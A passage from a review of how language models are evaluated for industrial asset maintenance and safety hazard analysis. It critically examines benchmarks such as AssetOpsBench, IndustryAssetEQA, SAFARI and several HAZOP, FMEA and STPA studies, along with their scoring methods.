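The description of the graph mattered more than the choice of model. With the first version of the prompt, the graph system passed 55% of the questions, less than the documents baseline even under the generous scorer. Adding examples and a list of data fields raised this to 78%, and adding real values from the data raised it to 83%. These are sensible revisions that a company would also make, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru made them after seeing failures on the same 139 questions they then reported. Without a fresh set of questions, no one can tell how much of the improvement would carry over. In the AssetOpsBench competition, teams' planning scores fell by an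 average of 11 points when they moved from public to hidden questions.

All of this is still compatible with the idea that having the model write queries helps with questions about stored records. GPT-4o with the graph passed 32 of the 36 work-order questions, the type the smaller models had failed. It passed only 8 of a group of 20 questions that needed several agents, and 12 of those 20 required a forecast.

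But the study can't show that the database has to be a graph, because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru didn't test the same records in ordinary tables with SQL queries, a gap they acknowledge. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, since they work for VaidhyaMegha, the company behind Samyama, the graph database in the study. To their credit, they published the less flattering scores and most of the caveats themselves.

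### The 99% figure

The same study reports 99% (137 of 139 questions) for a version with no language model. Programs look for keywords in the question and run a prepared query, which takes 63 milliseconds on average. As described earlier, 53 of the 139 answers didn't use a query.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge this: "We wrote the answers". They built the programs around the benchmark's types of question and would have to write new ones for another benchmark. The 99% therefore measures how well developers can prepare for questions they have already seen. That is still useful to know, because many questions in a plant recur. If a shift supervisor asks for the number of open alarms every morning, a prepared query will be faster than a language model and will count the same way each time.

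On a larger set of 467 questions, the scoring programs passed every answer, including those to 88 questions about equipment types missing from the original graph. A model judge accepted only 72 of the answers that another version of the system gave to those 88 questions. The two versions gave different answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a scorer that passes all 467 answers is too lenient to be informative.

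Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote 40 questions of their own, such as which equipment a failure of Chiller 6 would affect. The graph system passed all 40, and GPT-4o without the graph passed 34. One of the eight scoring criteria was use of the graph, so a system without a graph was bound to do badly on it. GPT-4o also used an average of only 632 tokens per question, which leaves little room for the plant's records, so it is odd that it passed 34 questions about one particular plant.

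### Writing the model's own facts into the database

The 88 questions about missing equipment led to the most novel part of the study, in which a language model writes the missing entries and the database tags them as model-derived. This takes about 34 seconds per equipment type. The system then answers later questions about, for example, electric motors from the stored entries instead of generating them again.

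Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say that this raised the share of equipment types the system could answer questions about from zero to 100%, but this only means that every type now had some entries. The 72 accepted answers out of 88 are better evidence. Results were weakest for electric motors (5 of 9) and reciprocating engines (6 of 10), mostly because the model left out a failure mode that the reference answer included.

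The study has no control in which the same model answers the 88 questions directly. The facts come from the model's memory with or without the graph, so 72 out of 88 is a closed-book score. The graph may have added speed and consistency but not accuracy.

It also adds the risk that a wrong entry in the database will be returned whenever anyone asks about motors, whereas a wrong answer in a chat usually reaches only the person who asked. Asking again won't expose the error, because the system will find the same entry each time. Other software can also read the entries and may ignore the tags.

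Reusing stored answers can also go wrong when the answers themselves are correct. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 project reports, most of them unpublished, that extend AssetOpsBench. One project stored answers and reused them for questions with similar wording. About a quarter of its matches were wrong, often because two nearly identical questions were about different machines.

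Until someone has checked the model's entries against an authority such as ISO 14224, the standard for equipment reliability data, it would be safer to keep them in a separate database that engineers can review.

### Adding records, a failure graph and a risk model one at a time

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) adds data sources to a model step by step, so it is easier to see what each contributes. It uses four public datasets, covering rotating machinery, jet engines, a hydraulic test rig and a production system. For each question, software summarises a window of sensor readings as averages, ranges and trends. A failure graph supplies 63 failure modes and the parts they affect. A simple statistical model estimates the risk of failure before and after a change such as a repair. The prompt requires the language model to cite its evidence, and a program checks the citations.

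These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Diagnosis matches the expert-checked label | Explanation follows from the evidence | "What if" answer agrees with the risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| With sensor records | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| With the failure graph as well | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| With required citations as well | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Full system, including the risk model | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

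The sensor records improved the diagnoses by 9 points. The failure graph added another 2 points for GPT-4o-mini and nothing for Claude Sonnet 4, the other model in the study. Requiring citations, which added no data, improved the diagnoses most.

The graph did have a large effect on the explanations, but the measure favours it. An automatic checker tests whether each explanation follows from the evidence, which includes the graph. If the graph contains the statement that worn bearings cause vibration, the model will probably repeat it, and the checker will find support for it. Repeating the graph is a benefit if the graph is right, but the checker's support is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct for the machine in question.

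The jump in the last column has a similar cause. The "correct" answer to a what-if question is whatever the risk model gives, and only the full system can consult that model. Shyalika and colleagues say that the estimates are not proven causal effects. The 0.88 therefore measures how often the language model reported the risk model's calculation faithfully, and it still got the direction of the change wrong about one time in eight.

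Shyalika and colleagues also removed parts from the finished system, with much larger effects. Without the failure graph, the average of three checks (valid structure, evidence and diagnosis) fell from 0.89 to 0.35. GPT-4o-mini on its own averages 0.50 on the same checks, and a system missing only the graph shouldn't do worse than one with no added parts. The other parts probably rely on entries from the graph and break when there are none. If so, the removal test shows how much the parts depend on each other, and the step-by-step results are a better guide to how much the graph contributes.

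Ten experts then graded answers to 22 questions without being told which system had written them.

| Experts' judgement | Model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 46% | 97% |
| Grounding in the data, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Severe overclaims | 28% | 2% |

This is the most persuasive evidence in the study, because people graded the answers and agreed with one another fairly well. Severe overclaims fell from 28% to 2%, a drop large enough to matter in a plant. But 28% of 22 questions is only about six, so a different choice of questions could change the figure a lot. The experts may also have been able to guess which answers came from the full system, since those answers cite sensor readings and give numerical risks.

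The experts compared the complete system with a bare model, so their grades can't show how much of the improvement came from the failure graph. Based on the automatic scores, the sensor records and the citation rule probably improved the diagnoses more than the graph did. Having the experts also grade the version that lacked only the graph would have been informative.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

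*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of using the same training questions. The questions come from FailureSensorIQ, a set of 2,667 multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures in ten types of equipment. Damarla and Zhu held back 534 of them for testing.

Their retrieval method uses no language model to write or choose an answer. It turns each option into a short query, such as whether oil debris is relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor. It then finds the two most similar training options that were right and the two most similar that were wrong, and calculates

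score = average similarity to the right ones − 0.75 × average similarity to the wrong ones.

The method chooses the option with the highest score as its answer. It searches through answered questions rather than reference material such as a manual.

| Method | Original questions | Simple changes | Complex changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval method | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
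| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning was clearly the most accurate method on the original questions, and it stayed ahead when the researchers shuffled the options, changed their labels, reworded the questions or added distractors. But every method lost close to half of its accuracy or more under these changes. The fine-tuned model's 88% accuracy would be a poor guide to its performance in a plant, where questions aren't worded as they are in the test.

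Some of the drop comes from a harder format. The altered questions could have more than one right answer, and the untrained model's 15% is below the 28% or so that random guessing would score on the original questions. Accuracy on the original questions also fell as the number of options rose from two to five, from 99% to 82% for the fine-tuned model and from 94% to 60% for the best retrieval method.

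The high scores on the original questions may also come partly from how Damarla and Zhu divided them into training and test sets. They did this at random, so questions about the same failure in the same machine can appear in both sets with different options. A search method reaches 73% by matching similar questions, which suggests that this happened often. A harder test would hold back whole types of equipment, for instance by training on pumps and fans and testing on transformers.

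The comparison doesn't show whether a company should choose retrieval or fine-tuning, because the retrieval method had no language model to interpret what it found. The closest test to combining retrieval with a language model put a few answered examples in Qwen's prompt. Qwen scored 54.5%, slightly lower than it did without examples.

### Richer records in the prompt

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five prompting methods for reducing hallucination in GPT-5. They work at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, and chose problems from their own use of language models. They ran one fixed task 100 times for each method and used GPT-5 itself to judge whether the result was better than an ordinary answer.

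| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explanatory fields to equipment records | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the work among four specialised agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Put a glossary of abbreviations in the prompt | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat until two answers are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write from them | 34 | 25 | 41 |

The first procedure changes the data. A raw record might show only that valve "CHW-V-01" has the value 100. The enriched record adds that this is a chilled water supply valve, that 20–80% is normal, that more than 95% for five minutes is a fault, and which pump the valve depends on. Engineers would prefer the enriched record, and a model plausibly does better with it too.

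A score of 100 out of 100 is much weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it comes from one question about warm air in a building, asked 100 times. It shows that the judge's preference is stable, but not that the procedure works on other faults. The enriched records also contain a field describing what each fault leads to, and the valve's entry mentions warm air downstream, which comes close to putting the answer in the prompt.

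In the example Freeman and colleagues give, both answers would send a technician to the same expansion valve, though the enriched answer explains the mechanism better and uses the correct technical terms. Freeman and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may prefer longer answers. One person reviewed 20 of the comparisons and agreed that the enriched answers were more useful, but thought the judge penalized wordiness too little.

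The last procedure failed because the model that wrote the final answer received only the extracted facts, and the extraction had dropped requirements such as monitoring and security. When Freeman and colleagues also supplied the original request, 8 of 10 answers were better than the ordinary ones. Ten runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but any system that summarises records before passing them to the model could lose information in the same way.

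### Tools, text and company databases

PHMForge, a set of 99 expert-written questions on predicting equipment failures, comes closest to changing only the data source. According to the summary in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the best agent, which could run 39 specialised calculation tools, got 80.8% right. Five of the questions were about the remaining life of lithium-ion batteries. The agent passed all five on each of three attempts when it could run the tools, but only one on all three attempts when it received equivalent evidence as retrieved text. Five questions is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because estimating battery life requires a calculation that retrieved text doesn't perform.

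Removing all the specialised tools cut the overall score from 80.8% to 25%. The score was 48.6% on vague questions of the sort operators ask, compared with 80.6% on precise ones. On questions in the same format, the score was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors.

Another project report compared two ways of supplying knowledge to Llama 4 Maverick on ten AssetOpsBench questions. One search per question gave 50–68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds. Letting the model search repeatedly gave about 90% but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. Two minutes is fine for planning next month's maintenance but may be too slow during an alarm.

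AssetOpsBench's data are small and tidy by company standards. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from ServiceNow Research, is closer to the size of a real company's systems, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Agents carry out office tasks that take several steps, and many of their actions can't be undone. Programs then query the database to check whether the agent reached the goal, followed policy and left everything else intact. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found in July that the best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 51% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50%.

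That score measures more than the ability to write a correct query, since the agents also change records through tools. Answering a question about alarm counts is easier, and a mistake does less harm. But the 51% is a useful warning for any company that wants its system to create or close work orders as well as answer questions about them.

### What else changed along with the data

Only some of these designs isolate the data source. The battery test does so fairly well, because it keeps the model and the evidence the same and changes how the evidence is used. The first steps of IndustryAssetEQA, where Shyalika and colleagues add records to a model and then add the failure graph, also do so fairly well. The knowledge-graph study does not, because it changes the database, how the model accesses it, the prompts, the scorer and the judge together.

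This matters because changes that leave the data alone can move scores by just as much:

| Change, with the data unchanged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 plans every step in advance (AssetOpsBench) | 65% | 38% |
| Specialist agents may ask for clarification (AssetOpsBench, Llama 4 Maverick) | 59% | 66% |
| Better prompts and a better description of the graph (knowledge-graph study) | 55% | 83% |
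| Different organisation of the agent's steps (a project on power transformers) | 43% | 56% |

The rows use different scorers, so their scores aren't comparable. Still, the 6-point gain from the graph under the stricter scoring is smaller than any of these changes, and some of that gain could well come from better prompts.

A better experiment would store the same plant records as plain files, SQL tables and a graph, and test the same model on each version. The researchers would put equal effort into tuning the prompts for each version, using questions that aren't in the final test. Programs would check counts and dates against known answers, and experts would grade only the diagnoses. The researchers would also run each question several times to measure the variation between runs, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave for later work because they report a single run.

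The choice of model would matter too. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are far behind the models that companies can buy at the end of 2026. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru expect some of the graph's advantage to shrink as agents get better at writing scripts that search raw files. A current model might do nearly as well with a folder of spreadsheets as with the graph, as long as the files use only one name for each chiller.

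## Comparisons with hazard analyses written by safety engineers

Hazard analyses are harder to grade than questions with one right answer, such as how many alarms a plant had last year, which a program can check. Engineers have to decide what could go wrong with a product or plant, often before it is built, and how much protection each hazard needs. Researchers test language models by comparing their analyses with ones written by safety engineers, or by asking engineers to judge the models' drafts.

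A mistake in a hazard analysis can go unnoticed for years. If the engineers leave out a hazard, nobody designs a protection against it. If they rate a hazard too low, its protection gets less testing than it needs, and if they rate it too high, the company pays for unnecessary work.

### From three judgements to a safety level

The car industry's method of hazard analysis is the easiest to mark because it ends in a single rating. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment early in the design. Engineers combine a malfunction, such as a motor driving the wheels without a command, with a driving situation to get a "hazardous event". They then assign the event a class on each of three scales. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir,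 Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes the scales as follows.

| Class | Severity of the harm | Exposure to the situation | Controllability by drivers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% could |
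| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

A lookup table in the standard turns the three classes into a safety level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). It can also give QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough and the standard's safety requirements don't apply. The table's 36 entries depend only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event in class 0 on any scale needs no safety level.

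Suppose a car speeds up by itself towards a pedestrian crossing in a town. Someone could die, so the severity is 3. Most people drive in towns on almost every trip, so the exposure is 4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could brake or steer away in time, the controllability is 3 and the total is 10, which gives level D. If the engineers think slightly more than 90% could, the controllability is 2 and the level drops to C.

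So the difference between D and C can depend on whether 89% or 91% of drivers would cope with a failure that hardly any of them have ever experienced. Khastgir and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain how to work this out. The level affects, among other things, how engineers test individual pieces of software. The standard "highly recommends" fault injection (deliberately introducing faults to see how the software copes) at level D, but only "recommends" it at level C.

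### SAFARI's 3,000 industrial cases

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this method in *SAFARI*, using 3,000 cases from real vehicle projects. Certified functional-safety engineers had written the original analyses in workshops. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The cases differ only in the situation, which covers the road, weather, visibility, speeds, distances, who else is there, and whether the car has a driver.

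The researchers set aside 1,000 cases for the test. For each one, the model received the situation in eleven fields and three past cases with the engineers' answers, which the software had retrieved from a separate set of 1,600. In this respect, the test resembles how a company would use an industrial knowledge model, with its own earlier analyses as reference material.

In the first task, the model had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it had to choose the exposure, severity and controllability classes, write a safety goal, and estimate how long the fault could last before the hazardous event happened. Software then looked up the safety level from the three classes, so a wrong level always meant that the model had chosen at least one class wrongly.

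Another language model marked the written answers against the engineers' versions, and its marks correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

With the three examples in the prompt, all nine models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 out of 1 at naming the people at risk. This is an easy task, though, because the input already gives the other road user and whether a driver is present.

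The models' accounts of how the event comes about matched the engineers' poorly. No model scored above 0.200, which corresponds to an average mark of 1.8 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. A mark this low means that the models' hazard narratives usually differed from the engineers', though they may well be plausible, as Wu and colleagues describe them.

The printed example suggests one reason the model lost marks. A car travelling at 40 km/h is 33 metres behind another travelling at 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill urban road and collides with the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle in front. It left out the distance, which affects whether the driver can stop in time. It also left out the slope, but the printed situation doesn't mention one. If the model's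 input didn't either, it lost some marks for details it couldn't have known.

### Scores for the safety level

Wu and colleagues scored the ratings mainly with macro-F1. F1 works as it did for the multiple-answer questions in IndustrialKnowEval, except that each safety level gets its own score. For level C, the score is high only if most of the model's C ratings match the engineers' and the model gives a C to most of the cases the engineers rated C. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the levels' F1 scores, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

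The choice between accuracy and macro-F1 matters because safety levels are unevenly distributed. If 60% of the cases were QM, a program that always answered QM would be right 60% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.75 for QM and zero for A, B and C, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.19. The engineers' answers in SAFARI include only these four levels, not D.

As a baseline, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses a few rules of thumb and no language model. It sets severity to 3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases it on the difference in speed. It sets controllability to 2 if there is no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and to 0 otherwise. They ran each of the nine models with and without written-out reasoning, which makes 18 runs to compare with the program.

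| Judgement | Best model's macro-F1 | Rules of thumb | Model runs that scored below the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Safety level | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The best macro-F1 for the safety level, 0.261, is very low, since choosing one of the four levels at random would give 0.25 at most. GPT-5.5 showed some ability at the task, matching the engineers' level in 41.5% of cases, but it was clearly weak on the less common levels.

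A rule that considers two facts about the situation did better on controllability than most of the models. In one case, a car is slowing down at an urban junction at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers and the model both chose severity 3 and exposure 4, but the engineers chose controllability 1, which gives level B, and the model chose 3, which gives level D. The engineers chose 1 because the driver is already slowing down and has room to react. At 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover 33 metres. Wu and colleagues think the model based its rating on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the chance of avoiding it.

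A tool that rates too many events D costs a company money rather than endangering people, but it also makes it harder for engineers to see which events need the most attention.

The rules of thumb are a rather weak baseline. Because the input is structured data and 1,600 solved cases were available, an ordinary classifier trained on those cases would have been a natural comparison. Copying the rating of the most similar past case would have been even simpler. If either method had beaten GPT-5.5, a company would have little reason to use a language model for the rating.

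SAFARI doesn't include GPT-6 or any of Anthropic's models, so the scores may understate what the strongest models at the end of 2026 can do. The scores also cover only one malfunction, and a model might do better on failures where the outcome depends less on how a driver reacts.

### Written-out reasoning and missed safety requirements

Engineers often ask a model to explain its reasoning before it answers, partly because an explanation is easier to check than an answer given only as a letter. Wu and colleagues tested this practice by rerunning every model with the same examples and an instruction to explain its causal reasoning first.

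The explanations led the models to make the most dangerous kind of error far more often, which is to rate a case QM when the engineers had rated it A, B or C. Averaged over the nine models, the share of A, B and C cases rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A team that accepted one of these QM ratings would have dropped the standard's safety requirements for a hazard that the original engineers thought needed them.

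The share of cases given the right level rose for at least six of the nine models when they explained themselves. Qwen3.5-122B went from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest accuracy in the study. Because QM is very common in the data, a model that answers QM more often will get more cases right but also miss more real requirements. A company that chose its model and prompt by accuracy could easily end up with a combination that overlooks hazards.

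Wu and colleagues don't explain the shift towards QM. Possibly, a model that describes a scene at length generates more reasons why the driver would cope. Controllability scores did fall for all nine models, and even the best dropped to 0.082, well below the rules of thumb. But this is a guess that would need a closer look at the explanations to confirm.

Written reasoning did reduce the average error in the time estimate for eight of the nine models, and roughly halved it for Qwen3.5-122B. This makes sense because estimating a time involves working through speeds and distances.

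### Drafting lists of hazards

Hazards must be identified before they can be rated. Several studies have tested models on identifying them, using three methods.

Process plants use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's piping diagram section by section and considers deviations such as "no flow" or "high pressure". For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the safeguards in a worksheet. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram and the same prompt and compared the worksheets they produced with one that experts had prepared. (The study sometimes appears under the wrong name. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, credits it to Qi, but the paper by Qi, Zhao and colleagues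 (2025), *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, is about another method.)

All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity can be high even when validity is low because worksheets for the same plant share most of their vocabulary. A scenario can mention the right vessel, the right deviation and a familiar consequence, and still give a cause that could never produce it. Text similarity is therefore a bad way to judge a hazard analysis.

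Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to separate them from the other 21. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures, which work only if people follow them, so a reviewer would also have to think of the relief valves and automatic shutdowns.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so newer models would probably produce a higher share of valid scenarios. However, SAFARI tested much newer models, and its results suggest that the problem may remain.

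A study of consumer products gives a clearer comparison between listing failures and rating them, because the same people judged both. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 write an FMEA and safety advice for six products, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. They ran it on 4 November 2023, so the results are for a model that is now three years old. Thirteen product safety professionals each judged the output for one or two products, giving 24 assessments.

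| Part of the analysis | Good, very good or excellent | Poor or fair |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy of the failure modes | 71% | 29% |
| Severity numbers | 46% | 54% |
| Likelihood numbers | 30% | 70% |
| Detection numbers | 35% | 65% |

FMEA users score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. One expert remarked that nearly all the hazards had high scores for likelihood and difficulty of detection. If every failure scores high, users can't tell from the result which ones are urgent. Another expert wrote that it wasn't clear "what data informs the numbers". There were no data, because the model had only the product's name to go on.

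The lists were better but still had important gaps. The analysis of fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, the part most likely to injure someone if it bursts. ChatGPT also confused failures with their causes, and some of its advice was silly, such as building eye protection into a hammer.

Collier and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each found some hazards the others missed. Combining several lists would therefore improve coverage, but merging them by hand took a lot of work. Rewriting the prompts for ChatGPT 3.5 didn't remove its main weaknesses.

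Chatbots seem to write better hazard analyses when they are given real records. In *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, Renu (2025) gave a chatbot US vehicle recall data before asking it for FMEA entries on two products. The entries were more specific than those it wrote without the data, and their technical terms fitted the product better. Specific entries can still be wrong, but they are easier to check. For example, an engineer can look up whether a particular seal has failed before. An entry such as "the component may wear out" is true of nearly everything, so checking it tells the engineer little.

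### Unsafe commands and very long lists

The third method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for systems where accidents can happen even when no part has broken. Its users draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then consider four ways each command could cause harm: it isn't given, it is given when it shouldn't be, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. An automatic brake that comes on during take-off is an example of the second.

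With 20 commands there are up to 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four kinds of cause for each gives up to 320 loss scenarios. Language models are attractive for this work because it is repetitive.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. The researchers gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios to be correct and useful. The paper reports that earlier studies had found about half or less of the models' output to be correct.

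The score of 49 out of 50 is too high. The prompt contained hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. One was about a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, although they have nothing to do with aircraft brakes. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios count as correct and useful, or 54%, which is close to what the earlier studies found. The 39 unsafe control actions all concerned the brakes, so they don't have this problem.

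Software can make the listing of unsafe control actions more systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts show that the tool covers the combinations, but not that the entries are right. The model also draws the diagram that the slots are based on, so any controller or command missing from the diagram will be missing from the list.

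Tetteh and colleagues also mention faults common in such tools, including citing a safety standard that doesn't exist and writing requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". A review of 90 papers by Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, found similar complaints across the field that models miss rare hazards, repeat themselves, write generic entries and propose weak protections.

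A flawed list can still be useful, because an engineer can delete invalid scenarios, and one good idea the team hadn't thought of may justify the time. The main danger is omission, because reading the list won't reveal a missing hazard. Most of these studies measured what share of the model's entries were valid rather than what share of the real hazards it found, which matters more in a safety analysis.

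Reviewing a draft list might save an engineer some time, but reviewing a rating properly takes about as long as making one. "Controllability 2" looks just as reasonable as "controllability 3", so the engineer has to work through the same question the model was supposed to answer. Engineers may not do this carefully when they already have a draft rating. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend treating a model's risk scores as candidates for an expert to decide on, with the reasons recorded.

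### When competent engineers disagree

All of these comparisons treat the experts' view as correct. In SAFARI, two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. If engineers agree on safety levels about that often, disagreement among them can't explain why GPT-5.5 matched their level only 41.5% of the time.

But the 90% probably overstates how much engineers agree. The reviewers had first calibrated on the definitions and difficult cases. They were also checking someone else's ratings, and it is easier to accept a reasonable rating than to reach the same one independently.

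Khastgir and colleagues asked twelve practitioners to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, without giving them a rating to start from. Eight of the practitioners were specialists in automotive functional safety. The twelve worked in three groups and had 25 minutes per round. After the first round, the researchers reshuffled the groups and asked them to rate the same events again.

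| Event | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | A, B, C | C, C, QM |
| Pod brakes when it shouldn't | QM, A, B | A, A, QM |

For the first event, the ratings ranged from no safety requirement to the second-strictest level. Over the two rounds, the groups in only two of the twelve possible pairs gave the same level. By that measure, the specialists agreed with each other less often than GPT-5.5 agreed with SAFARI's engineers.

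The comparison isn't fair to the specialists, though. They were rating an unfamiliar vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, using a standard written for ordinary cars, and controllability is hard to judge without a driver. The comparison also covers only two events. Still, the workshop shows that experienced people can reach quite different conclusions about the same event.

The researchers then gave the groups written rules for severity and controllability, such as speed limits for each class. In the next round, the three groups still gave three different levels for each event, partly because they interpreted the rules differently. In the last round, all three gave level A for the unwanted braking but still disagreed about the collision. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose the top class, but for the collision, exposure ratings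 varied more than severity or controllability ratings.

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) also depends on judgement. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method tends to miss problems at the boundaries between subsystems. A model that found such a problem would lose marks if it were scored against an FMEA that had missed it.

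Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which hazards could lead to which losses, and compared its answers with the handbook's. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links the model proposed weren't in the handbook. One of them connected unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient. That link is obviously right, and its absence seems to be an oversight in the handbook. Some of the other extra links may well have been wrong, but the score counts every extra link as a mistake.

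Differences in wording also make analyses hard to compare. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses from different models, their software reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version that compared words still had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than one that compared meanings. A simple comparison with an expert document can therefore underrate a good analysis. The similarity scores in the HAZOP study had the opposite problem and overrated bad scenarios.

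The experts' ratings may also be biased toward lower safety levels. Khastgir and colleagues write that car companies prefer lower levels because they are cheaper to meet, and that this can affect the ratings. If so, some of SAFARI's reference levels are too low, and a model that chose a higher one may sometimes have been right. The same bias would make the models' wrong QM ratings look worse, because the models dropped requirements that even engineers under pressure to save money had kept.

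A better test would have several teams rate the same cases independently and then compare the model with each team. A model that agreed with the teams on 55% of the levels would be almost as good as another team if the teams agreed with each other on 60%, but poor if they agreed on 90%. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend using unpublished or newly written cases, because published ones may be in the models' training data.

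The scoring should also account for the size and direction of an error, since rating a C event as B is a much smaller mistake than rating it as QM. Cases where every team gives level A or higher and the model gives QM would be worth counting separately, because disagreement among engineers couldn't explain them.

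## What deployed industrial systems report

Tests of hazard analyses, like nearly all the tests so far, take place away from the plant. A company that has deployed a system can also count results, such as how many batches of steel met their target or how often a compressor stopped. Chinese companies and newspapers publish many such figures, but most are for prediction models, which take numbers such as temperatures and vibration levels and return another number or a warning. Good results from a prediction model don't show that engineers can rely on what a language model writes, even when one product contains both.

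### A maintenance assistant for 1,500 machines

IBM's Condition Insight shows maintenance staff text written by a language model. An engineer selects a machine in the company's maintenance management program and gets an overall condition, a few findings and a list of recommended actions (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*).

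Ordinary software prepares the evidence before it reaches the language model. The software reads work orders, alerts, health scores, FMEA entries and "meters" (occasional readings such as temperature or running hours), but not the raw sensor stream. For temperatures, it flags sudden jumps and readings many standard deviations from the average. Running hours should only go up, so it checks the change between readings. A decrease means that someone reset the counter, and a long flat stretch may mean that the machine was idle.

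The software also has to link free-text work orders to failure mechanisms. It turns both into vectors and looks for the matching with the smallest total distance, with a penalty for leaving a work order or mechanism partly unmatched. Allowing some to go unmatched is sensible because many work orders don't concern a failure. O'Donncha and colleagues call this whole stage deterministic, meaning that the same records always give the same result, so rerunning it on those records will repeat any wrong matches.

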